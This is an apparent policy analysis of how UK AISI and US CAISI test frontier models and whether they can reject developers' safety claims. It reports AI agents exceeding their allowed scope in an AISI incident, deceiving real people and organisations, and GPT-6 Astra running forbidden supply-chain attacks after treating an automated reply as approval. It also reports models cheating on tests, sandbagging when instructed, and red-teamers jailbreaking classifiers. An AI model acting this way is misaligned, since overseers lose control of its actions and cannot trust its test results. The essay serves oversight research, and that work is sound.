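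A run on Zero Energy counted as a success if the agent obtained one secret credential, which gives administrative control of the company's research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished and that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut a twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

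However, a mistake in the set-up, which AISI's own review missed, gave the models a better starting position than intended, with access to internal systems but no passwords. The result is good evidence of what these models can do once they have a foothold inside a network, but much weaker evidence that they could gain one. AISI plans to test the intended and actual starting positions separately in the next version of the range.

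AISI listed many other differences from a real attack. The range had automated protection but no security staff to respond to alarms. It was small, with no cloud services or real users, and its software lacked recent updates. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

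The test results refute any claim that these models cannot take over a hardened network by themselves from a position inside it. OpenAI was not claiming that, since it already rated both models at the critical level for cybersecurity in its own framework. The results provide no evidence on whether OpenAI's public safeguards work, because those safeguards were turned off for the test. AISI also did not study uplift, which is how much the models would help a human attacker.

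### How much ten attempts can establish

Other results are much harder to interpret because the model succeeds in only some attempts. AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May AISI tested a newer *checkpoint* (another saved version of the same model), which finished in 6 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. These results do not establish that the success rate doubled in a month.

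But ten attempts leave a lot of room for luck. We can express this with a Wilson interval, a range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with an observed count. If a model succeeds in a proportion *p* of *n* attempts, the ends of the 95% interval are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

For 3 successes in 10, this comes to 0.356 ± 0.248.

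| Model and range | Successes | 95% Wilson interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, The Last Ones, April | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Newer Mythos checkpoint, The Last Ones, May | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy, November | 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% |

The intervals for the two Mythos checkpoints overlap a great deal. Fisher's exact test compares the checkpoints directly. If they were equally good and the nine successes fell at random among the 20 runs, three or fewer would land in the April group 18.5% of the time. Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles this, so a difference at least this large would appear about 37% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.37).

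The runs don't establish that the newer checkpoint was better or that the two were equal. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need between 40 and 50 runs of each checkpoint to have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median price on Zero Energy, 45 runs would cost about $7,600, which is affordable. AISI has also released optstop, a tool that continues testing where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimates are stable.

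Small samples are enough to detect a large difference. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had made only three attempts at Zero Energy and failed them all, the comparison with GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes would give a *p* of about 0.002.

Close rankings deserve more suspicion. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, but AISI's figure in May was 3 of 10. On AISI's expert-level puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, but in April AISI had put Mythos Preview at 73% on expert-level tasks. Which model ranks higher depends on which Mythos Preview score one uses, and the two scores differ perhaps because the sets of tasks did.

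Partial results help because they show how far a failed run got. In April Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Counting only completed attacks can also exaggerate small improvements. A model that had to pass all 32 steps in a row, with the same chance of success at each, would finish 30% of attempts if that chance were 96.3% and 60% if it were 98.4%. Real agents can retry a step, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows how a gain of about two percentage points at each step could double the completion rate.

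### When every attempt fails

A developer that wants to show its model is safe would usually like to report that it never succeeded. Suppose the true chance of success on each attempt is *p*, and that the attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. The probability that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest *p* that the failures leave plausible, we set this to 5%:

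(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 failures, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. After 1,000, it could be 0.3%. With only ten failures the shortcut gives 30%, and the exact bound is 26%.

For safeguards, even a 0.3% success rate per attempt may be too high. At that rate, an attacker who made another 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A company with millions of users has to expect some of them to try that many times.

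The rule does not work for hours of red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Suppose a team spends 60 hours on the chemical-weapon model and finds no jailbreak. Those hours are not 60 independent attempts, because the same people return to the same ideas, and what they try in hour 40 depends on what they learned earlier. They may all share a blind spot, in which case another 60 hours would add little, while somebody with a different idea could succeed in ten minutes. Dividing 3 by 60 would give a bound of 5%, but it would be unclear what event that probability referred to.

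The time red-teamers need to break a model's safeguards is still a useful rough measure of the effort an attack takes. The time AISI's red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 release by AISI's parent department, DSIT. Every system they tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Expert hours may be a poor measure of the effort an attacker needs if the attacker has software that does the same work.

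One success can refute the claim that a model cannot do a task, but failures can only put an upper limit on its estimated success rate. In April, Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system. AISI warned at the time that this didn't show the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck in the office part of the network. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reported that a month later a newer checkpoint solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, so a safety case that relied on the April failure would have been out of date.

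A safety case based on inability is still possible. In November 2024, AISI published a template for one that argues a system has no offensive cyber capabilities. But the argument needs a safety margin, and it is much stronger if the model also fails at tasks well below the dangerous level, even with a generous budget and skilled people trying to help it.

For a success to count, the model must also have achieved it without cheating. AISI defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to achieve a task's goal, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). All five models in AISI's study of cheating cheated on cyber tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reported rates ranging from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs, which gives a fairly narrow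 confidence interval of about 11% to 18%.

If a scoring program checks only whether the agent found the hidden text, it may count a successful cheat as proof of hacking skill. Testers also need to read the transcripts, though a single run can last many hours. AISI has released software to help, including Transect, which lets evaluators follow an agent's work and decide which parts to examine closely.

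### From an accident to a test of conduct

The unsanctioned hacking of July 2026 happened during a capability test. AISI was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, and ran seven models 122 times in total, with internet access on and the developers' cyber classifiers off. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents targeted real people and organisations in 19 actions outside the test's scope, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused harm.

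The actions occurred in nine of AISI's 43 runs of Mythos 5, one of its 35 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the remaining 44 runs. Fisher's exact test would give a *p* of about 0.02 for the difference between these two models, but it assumes that the runs did not affect one another. In fact, one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent. AISI had also misconfigured the task in some runs, so that it seemed impossible to solve without going out of bounds. We cannot infer from these counts how often Mythos 5 would behave this way elsewhere.

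The results do show that an agent can deceive people without being told to. In some runs, agents went out of bounds even though they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly. But the rules were incomplete. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks that agents could attack and several that they could not, but did not explain how they could use the internet. That omission is hard to read as permission to deceive strangers, though it makes the less serious actions harder to judge. Scientific American reported that the agents did not break out of AISI's sandboxes, the isolated environments in which they ran.

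AISI also found the behaviour late because it was not monitoring the evaluation itself as it ran. Its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. AISI has since begun auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that its staff may have missed. Until it finishes, the absence of earlier reports is weak evidence that earlier models behaved well.

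By September AISI was deliberately testing for this conduct in a simulation, with no real systems at risk. With its classifiers off, GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned attack on the software supply chain (the shared code that other programs depend on) in 29.2% of runs. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

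This gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If AISI ran GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol equally often, it must have run each at least 48 times, because no smaller number produces both percentages. At 48 runs each, the counts would be 14 attacks for one model and 3 for the other, and Fisher's exact test gives a *p*-value of about 0.006.

AISI also checked whether unclear instructions caused the attacks. Even after AISI spelled out that the agent could target nothing beyond a list of local systems, GPT-6 Astra carried an attack through in some runs. The model often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor who answered "no" might have stopped some attacks, so the rate under real supervision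 could be lower.

OpenAI had reached a more favourable conclusion. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that, in a wider set of OpenAI's own tests, Astra broke safety and security rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Both findings could be correct, because a model may behave better on average across many situations but worse in one that earlier incidents had shown to be dangerous. OpenAI acknowledged something close to this on 9 September, when it added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

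AISI's method has a related weakness. Its testers could look for this attack because they had already seen one like it. AISI called detecting kinds of failure not seen in earlier models an "urgent and open technical question".

### Models that recognise tests

AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation of the September test, because GPT-6 Astra may have noticed signs that its surroundings were artificial and changed its behaviour. This could bias the result in either direction, since a model that detects a test might behave better than usual or might attack more freely because nothing in the simulation is real. In the July runs, AISI could not establish when the agents knew they were acting on the real internet, or how far they believed their surroundings were fictional.

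Hiding the signs is difficult. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment in which it put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. AISI had tried to conceal where the agent was running, but the agent still identified the organisation and one of the people operating it, and worked out when some of the institute's research had taken place.

In capability tests the main concern is *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance. OpenAI found that Astra could do this undetected when researchers instructed it to. That does not show that the model would do so without instruction, but it weakens any argument that relies on low scores. High scores are less vulnerable because a model cannot fake an ability it lacks, as long as the testers have ruled out cheating. If a model can recognize tests, testers therefore have another reason to doubt that a failure reflects inability,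 but a verified success counts as much as before.

### Short windows and changing versions

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its own account of the model's risks and tests, on 17 November, four days after the testing ended. The median run of the slower GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours, so only two such runs could fit one after the other in four days. Testers can run many copies at once, but they still need time to read transcripts, correct mistakes and repeat runs. A set-up error like the one in Zero Energy is much easier to fix in the first week of a month-long test than on the last day of a short one.

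AISI's results became public on 1 December, about two weeks after the model's release. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter safeguards against high-risk cybersecurity help. A change in safeguards usually leaves a finding about capability valid, but it may invalidate a finding about the safeguards, since a new classifier can block an old jailbreak or introduce a new gap.

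A model's capability can also change if the developer trains it further before release. An institute could check for this by repeating a few runs on the released version. For GPT-6.2 Astra, three median runs on Zero Energy would cost about $500 and take less than a day if AISI ran them at the same time. But OpenAI would first have to agree to switch the safeguards off again.

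## Whether an institute can reject a developer's safety claim

Even if AISI tests the final version of a model, makes no mistakes and has plenty of time, somebody still has to decide whether the results justify rejecting the developer's safety claim. Neither institute's mandate gives its staff the power to make that decision. But the mandates leave them more room to disagree with a developer than the phrase "not a regulator" suggests.

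### What the mandates allow

When the UK government set up AISI, it said the institute would not regulate, certify systems as safe or take responsibility for releases. It expected AISI's evaluations to "enable better informed decision-making by governments and companies" and to give early warning of some of the most worrying risks. Developers would still be responsible for testing their own systems, and the government warned that evaluations alone could not make AI safe.

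Later official descriptions are similar. In a factsheet on AISI's first trends report, the UK government said the institute's work helps companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions". After the unsanctioned hacking of July 2026, AISI described its role as finding potential risks "before they reach the public". The factsheet makes AISI sound like an adviser, but the findings that AISI gave Anthropic on Fable 5's safeguards, and that Anthropic published, contain no recommendation about release.

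In AISI's founding paper, the government said that AISI would not aim to designate any system as "safe", but it did not rule out AISI finding a developer's argument inadequate. AISI could therefore report that a safety claim lacks support, although it could not make the developer withdraw the claim.

CAISI's remit is also voluntary, so its staff have no power to refuse a release. The House bill would not change that, but it would make CAISI an adviser in law by letting its director send recommendations to the National Security Council.

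### Four meanings of "reject"

An institute could reject a safety claim by refuting one of its premises, declining to endorse its conclusion, publishing a contrary judgement, or blocking the model's release.

An institute needs only access and skill to refute a premise of a developer's safety claim. If a developer claims that its safeguards withstand every universal jailbreak, a single successful one disproves the claim, whoever finds it. In 2025 Anthropic reported that testers from CAISI and AISI had found universal jailbreaks against its safeguards, including one produced by automatically improving a weaker attack. But a counterexample refutes only the premise it contradicts. The developer can repair the safeguards, or adopt a weaker premise (for example, that universal jailbreaks take a lot of effort to find) and keep the same conclusion.

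Either institute may decline to endorse a conclusion, and AISI does so every time, because it endorses no system as safe. For that reason its refusal carries no information. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 70% chance that a safety claim is sound. If AISI withholds its endorsement from sound and unsound claims alike, then

P(sound | no endorsement) = (0.7 × 1) / (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1) = 0.7

and the observer has learned nothing. Now suppose instead that AISI endorsed 80% of sound claims and 10% of unsound ones. Silence would then be bad news:

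P(sound | no endorsement) = (0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 0.34

Private testers sometimes support a developer's conclusion. Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that the model remained well below the company's human engineers at AI research and development. It added that testing by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, was consistent with this conclusion. Readers would have reason to notice if METR declined to agree next time.

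AISI may publish findings that contradict a developer's, at least in some cases. Its September 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks came close to contradicting OpenAI, which had described the model as better behaved overall than GPT-5.6 Sol, but AISI did not declare that broader claim false. CAISI has published unfavourable results about Chinese models, which is different from ruling on a developer's safety claim, and it has since halted its public assessments. Whether either institute may publish over a developer's objection depends on access terms that are mostly private.

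Neither institute has the authority to block a release, and neither has done so. On 12 June 2026, the US government used export-control powers, which CAISI does not have, to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* described this as the first time the administration had ordered an AI company to restrict access to a model.

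### The claim at Fable 5's launch

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which the company offered only to a small group of trusted partners. The two differ in their safeguards. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

Anthropic said in its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that it had made the model "safe for general use". It reported that an external bug bounty, which paid people to break the safeguards, had produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours. It added that outside red-teaming organisations had also found none "on long-form agentic tasks so far", though AISI had "made progress towards one within a brief initial testing window".

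A footnote defined a universal jailbreak as any prompt, script or harness (the software that runs a model) that lets someone use the model "as if its safeguards were not present". This definition is so demanding that an attack could be very useful to a criminal without meeting it.

Anthropic's launch post and system card together amount to the argument below, although Anthropic did not present its claim as a formal safety case.

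| Step | Anthropic's main evidence | Effect of AISI's interim findings on safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards, the model could help attackers do serious damage | Mythos 5's results in cyber tests, including AISI's | None |
| The classifiers catch dangerous requests when nobody tries to evade them | They flagged 407 of 410 runs on a test of writing software exploits | None |
| Evading them across most cyber tasks takes long, expert work | The bug bounty, outside red-teamers and internal attacks | Weakened |
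| Anthropic would detect and stop a universal jailbreak before attackers used it at scale | Monitoring, and a new rule that it keeps customer data for 30 days | Not tested, but the argument now depends on it more |
| Fable 5 is therefore safe enough for general release | All the steps together | Less well supported, but not refuted |

AISI's capability tests supported the first step. Mythos 5 completed The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a corporate network, in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI judged that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them.

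AISI's findings on the safeguards were less favourable to Anthropic. Within a few hours, its red-teamers found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking. About two days later, they had extended it to agentic work, in which the model sometimes took several malicious steps. They could not reliably get the model to finish long tasks, but they were changing the attack in ways that might achieve this. They were still testing when Anthropic released the model.

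This weakens the third step in particular. Anthropic had written that it expected its classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". AISI's testers had worked for about two or three days and were still making progress. Their failure to finish in that time is weak evidence that the safeguards would last a week.

AISI's result also shows the limits of other tests. One of Anthropic's outside partners found that Fable 5 refused every harmful single-turn cyber request, even with any of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. AISI got answers to such requests within hours using an attack its own team developed. Both results can be right, because a classifier that blocks every published attack may still miss a new one.

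The bug bounty was weaker evidence than the launch post implied. According to the system card, its public part drew about 100,000 attempts and around 1,000 hours of effort, but participants were attacking Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. The private part targeted Fable 5 but received only 2,000 submissions, none of them successful. Unlike real attackers, participants could not run highly automated attacks, because they had no API access, and could not rewind a conversation after a classifier blocked it. AISI's few days of manual and automated work may therefore be better evidence of what a determined attacker could do than the bounty's 1,000 hours.

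Much of the safety claim still holds despite the caveat. As of 9 June, nobody had reported a universal jailbreak for long agentic tasks, so the literal claim was true. There was also evidence that Fable 5's safeguards were stronger than those of earlier models. Anthropic's automated attacker completed 5% of its tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7. AISI's finding does not contradict this comparison. AISI warned that it had adapted its methods to a new kind of test under time pressure, so the hours it spent did not measure relative robustness.

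Even a complete universal jailbreak would not automatically refute the conclusion. Anthropic acknowledged that preventing all such jailbreaks was probably impossible. It aimed to make any that remained take so much time and effort to find that it could stop them before anyone used them at scale.

We can use invented numbers to see how much this depends on detection. Suppose attackers find a universal jailbreak *k* times a year, and each one works for *t* days before Anthropic closes it. If the jailbreaks do not overlap, attackers have a working one for *k* × *t* days a year. With *k* = 4 and *t* = 3, that is 12 days. If AISI's progress means that *k* is really 12, the total triples to 36 days, and Anthropic would have to cut *t* to one day to get back to 12.

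AISI's red-teaming provides evidence about *k* but almost none about *t*. The launch post cites the data-retention rule as evidence about *t* but gives no measured detection time. A reviewer could therefore confirm everything AISI found and still not know whether Fable 5 was safe enough.

### AISI's work on safety cases

AISI has studied how to set out such arguments. In August 2024 it announced research on safety cases for models more advanced than any that then existed, focusing on autonomy and loss of control. Three months later it published *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, written with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The argument that a model cannot carry out cyber-attacks was plausible for some models in 2024, but it would not work for Mythos 5.

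AISI's research page *Safety Cases* lists five papers from December 2024 to June 2025. Two are the inability template and a general paper on the method. A third presents a case based on AI control, meaning measures that prevent serious harm even if the model is trying to cause it. A fourth sketches an argument based on debate, a training method in which AI systems criticise each other's answers to help a human judge. The fifth, an example safety case for safeguards against misuse, is the closest to Fable 5's circumstances.

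AISI breaks the task of showing that a system is safe into three parts: a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument linking the evidence to the claim. This breakdown alone would have helped with Fable 5, where the headline claim was that the model was safe for general use but the evidence concerned jailbreaks on cyber tasks.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes how a safety case could inform a decision about a major step such as deployment. The developer prepares the safety case before taking the step, and an independent third party reviews it. The paper recommends safety cases for company self-regulation as well as government regulation, so using one does not in itself mean that there is an adjudicator.

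An institute's reviewers may not be intellectually independent of the developers they review. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), AISI's later work on alignment safety cases builds directly on a framework by Clymer and colleagues and is part of a research direction that frontier developers have also adopted. A shared method makes arguments easier to compare, but if the method overlooks a problem, both the developer writing a safety case and the institute reviewing it are likely to miss it.

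### What a reviewer would need to reach a verdict

A reviewer needs a stated risk threshold to judge whether a developer passes or fails. Anthropic's cyber framework has two risk tiers, and the company placed Mythos 5 in the lower one. It added stronger safeguards anyway because the model had performed so well. This was cautious, but it means the framework did not determine how strong Fable 5's safeguards had to be.

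A correction to the system card illustrates the same problem. For about two weeks, its summary described Mythos 5's alignment risk (the risk that the model itself acts against people's intentions) as "low", while the detailed section described it as "very low". Anthropic changed the summary to "very low" on 25 June. Nobody outside the company could have worked out which was correct, because neither phrase came with a number.

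Anthropic has since moved towards a clearer standard. When it announced Fable 5's return, it said the industry needed a consistent way to assess jailbreaks and that it had begun to develop one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It also said that Fable 5's classifiers had a larger "safety margin" than those of earlier models, meaning they block more harmless requests to catch more harmful ones. For its next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". An outsider could check that claim more easily than "safe for general use", provided the severity levels are precise, but developers would be writing the standard by which others judge them.

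The second requirement is a burden of proof, which determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. On 9 June AISI had not completely broken the safeguards, but it had not finished trying. Anthropic was in effect free to launch unless AISI disproved its safety claim, and it did launch. If Anthropic had been required to prove the claim, the unfinished testing would have been a reason to wait.

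The right burden depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *H* be the harm from accepting an unsound claim, *D* the cost of refusing a sound one, and *p* the probability that the claim is unsound. Refusing is better on average if

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *D*

or, after rearranging, if *p* > *D* / (*D* + *H*).

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer's safety claim is unsound. If a wrong release would do 50 times as much harm as a needless delay, she should reject any claim with more than a 1/51 (about 2%) chance of being unsound, including this one. If the two mistakes would be equally harmful, the limit is 50% and she should accept the claim. More testing would improve her estimate of the chance, but the harm assigned to each mistake also depends on how much a society values new technology and how much it fears an attack. A technical institute has no special authority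 on that question, which is one reason to have ministers or legislators set the burden of proof in advance.

A reviewer also needs full access. AISI received the final version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, which was a real concession because it ruled out the complaint that testers had attacked an outdated version. But AISI had little time for testing, and its capability tests used early checkpoints of the model. To assess the whole argument, it would also need records of how fast Anthropic had detected past jailbreaks, how many it had initially missed, and what happened when people attacked the monitoring itself. AISI may be able to get some of this information, since in July 2026 it published early lessons from attacking frontier AI companies' internal monitors.

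Finally, the developer needs a right of reply, because testers make mistakes too. AISI's own review missed the set-up error in Zero Energy, and a developer that sees a draft verdict may notice such an error before anyone else.

The reviewer also needs a right of reply. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published three days after the launch, listed AISI among the teams that had red-teamed Fable 5's safeguards for "thousands of hours in total" and said that no testers had yet found a universal jailbreak. It left out AISI's progress towards one and dropped the earlier restriction to long agentic tasks. The new wording may have been accurate, but someone who read only this statement would take AISI's work as simple support for Anthropic's position. If AISI had published its own verdict, readers could have compared the two.

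Neither institute appears to have published a verdict on a developer's complete safety case or risk report (a broader account of the dangers from a company's models). Up to late October 2026, AISI's blog lists evaluations of particular capabilities, attacks on safeguards, incident reports and recommendations on technical practice, but no such verdict. The absence of a verdict from CAISI is harder to interpret because CAISI has stopped publishing assessments. Staff at either institute may have given companies their overall opinion in private.

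AISI's two statements in the system card show that it currently judges what a model can do, but not whether its safeguards are good enough. It introduced its conclusion about what Mythos 5 could attack with "We judge that". On the safeguards, it reported only what its red-teamers had achieved, with several warnings about how to interpret the results.

### Should the testers also judge?

The need for candour is a good reason to keep testers out of adjudication. Anthropic gave AISI the launch version of its safeguards and then published the awkward result. A developer might share less with an institute that could stop a launch, and the developer's lawyers would probably want to review every message to the testers.

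The invented bargaining example from earlier shows how large this effect could be. In that example, the developer would lose 30 from an adverse finding, and it shared three of its ten models. If a power to block releases raised that loss to 60, the highest chance of an adverse finding that the developer would accept would fall from 0.27 to 8/60, or about 0.13, and it would share only one model. A veto therefore makes little sense while access is voluntary. An adjudicator would need the power to demand models, and even then it might lose the informal help that testers use to decide where to look.

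How quickly an institute evaluates a model also matters. Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026, Fable 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 by early September. The Gottheimer–Lawler bill would allow up to 60 days for an evaluation, which is most of the time between these releases. Delay can also reduce safety, because the companies and agencies that defend computer networks want the new models too.

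The evidence is often too limited for a yes-or-no ruling. On 9 June, AISI's testers were steadily undermining the developer's safety claim but had not refuted it. An adjudicator would have had to accept or reject the claim anyway, whereas AISI could report that its work was unfinished, which was the most accurate answer available. A formal approval might also persuade customers that a model was safe when the institute had established only that a few days of attacks had not fully succeeded.

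When no independent body decides whether a safety claim is good enough, the developer decides by releasing the model. Anthropic had competitors and a commercial interest in launching on 9 June. Some of its judgements were also close. For example, it concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". There is a strong case for someone else to decide when a company is that unsure about a danger that would fall mainly on other people.

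In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Someone would have to establish those facts, and AISI and CAISI are obvious candidates, even if another body makes the final decision.

The arguments about candour, speed and evidence are stronger against a veto than against a published opinion. AISI could state which steps of a developer's argument the evidence supports, which it contradicts and which nobody has tested. For Fable 5, it might have marked the difficulty of evading the classifiers as "not established" and the speed of detection as "untested". Anthropic could still have launched the model, but with a public finding that its safety case was incomplete.

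To publish an opinion on a model, AISI would still need access to it, which it cannot take for granted. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, so AISI could not form its own view of the model by then. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the decision had caused concern in Whitehall and at AISI.

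## How findings change safeguards and releases inside companies

When a developer gives an institute access, the testers usually report any weakness privately to the developer's engineers first. The company reproduces the weakness, its engineers write a fix, and someone attacks the repaired system to test it. The company's leaders then decide whether to release the model, and the company may describe the episode in a system card. A finding can lead to a good repair without affecting the release, so it helps to track the repair and the release decision separately.

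### The repairs of 2025

The clearest example of a fast repair involves ChatGPT agent, a product that operates a computer and uses websites on a person's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) gives the company's account. CAISI's staff used early access to learn how the product worked, then attacked it after its release in July 2025 and found two security flaws. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites the user had logged in to.

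CAISI's staff at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of other protections. They later combined the flaws with a weakness in the AI agent itself, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day.

This repair protected people who were already using the product, but it came too late to affect the release. OpenAI does not say whether CAISI attacked the repaired version. The speed of a repair also depends on the flaw. Engineers can often fix an ordinary software vulnerability by changing some code, but a classifier that misses a whole type of dangerous request may need more training.

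AISI's work with OpenAI was slower and more continuous. From May 2025 its staff looked for universal jailbreaks against the company's safeguards on biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August. The two teams met roughly once a week. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked it again. OpenAI gave the testers its internal policies on biological misuse, the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and models with some guardrails removed.

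AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to engineering changes in the product, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and others to further training of the classifiers. OpenAI also corrected settings that had let harmful material pass without moderation. OpenAI does not say how long it took to fix the weaknesses these reports described, or whether it fixed all of them.

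According to OpenAI, AISI considered the full system substantially stronger by the end of testing. Finding a universal jailbreak now took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation alerts. OpenAI infers that monitoring would probably catch a real attacker, who would eventually be banned. But OpenAI had switched off account bans for AISI so that the testers could keep working. The exercise is therefore better evidence that an attack would trigger alerts than that OpenAI would act on them in time.

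Anthropic published its own account on the same day, 12 September 2025. Both institutes had tested several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers before and after deployment. These programs screen Claude's conversations for harmful content, and the institutes found several ways to get disguised or misleadingly labelled material past them. Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses and improved its detection in response to others. After one universal jailbreak, it redesigned its safeguard architecture because a patch would have dealt with only that attack. It was still using the most recent jailbreak to improve its defences when it published the account.

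The redesign is the largest change either company has credited to the institutes, and it may stop attacks that no tester has tried. But Anthropic gave no repair times or before-and-after measurements, so outsiders cannot tell how much the redesign helped.

The two governments endorse these accounts but add little detail. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* states that the work is meant to inform governments about AI's risks and to help developers strengthen their systems. It refers readers to the companies' posts for details. NIST also refers readers to those posts, and attributes the "concrete security improvements" in them to CAISI's research and evaluations. Four organisations therefore agree that the testing worked, but the detailed evidence comes from the two companies that made the fixes.

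### Who decides on a release

OpenAI says that before it launched GPT-6 Astra, staff wrote an internal Safeguards Report, the company's Safety Advisory Group used it to make a recommendation, and leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI published only a summary, because some details could help attackers. An institute's finding can inform such a report, but in this account the company alone makes the decision.

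OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, sets capability levels and requires stronger safeguards at higher ones. If a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity, OpenAI must have safeguards in place even for use inside the company. An institute could therefore have a large effect by showing that a model had reached a level the company had missed. But OpenAI makes the official assessment itself, so the result would have this effect only if OpenAI accepted it.

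Companies also decide which attacks count as serious. When private red-teamers report a jailbreak in an OpenAI model, the company first measures how much forbidden help the jailbreak makes available, then how much of its ability the model keeps. It asks for full records so its staff can reproduce the result. OpenAI says four private organisations tested Astra under this procedure and found no jailbreak that met the criteria. The procedure is a sensible way to rank repairs, but a jailbreak that is minor under the company's criteria might look serious to a government worried about a different attacker.

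On a page about its voluntary commitments, Anthropic lists AISI, CAISI and METR among the independent organisations that have tested its models, but the entry does not commit Anthropic to wait for test results or respond to them. Google said in 2025 that AISI was among the outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro. That statement is even less informative, because it includes no finding that could be traced to a decision.

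A company could bind itself more tightly by promising to consult an institute before each major release, to answer the institute's findings in writing, or to delay the release until it has resolved them. Astra shows how much the choice between these duties can matter.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

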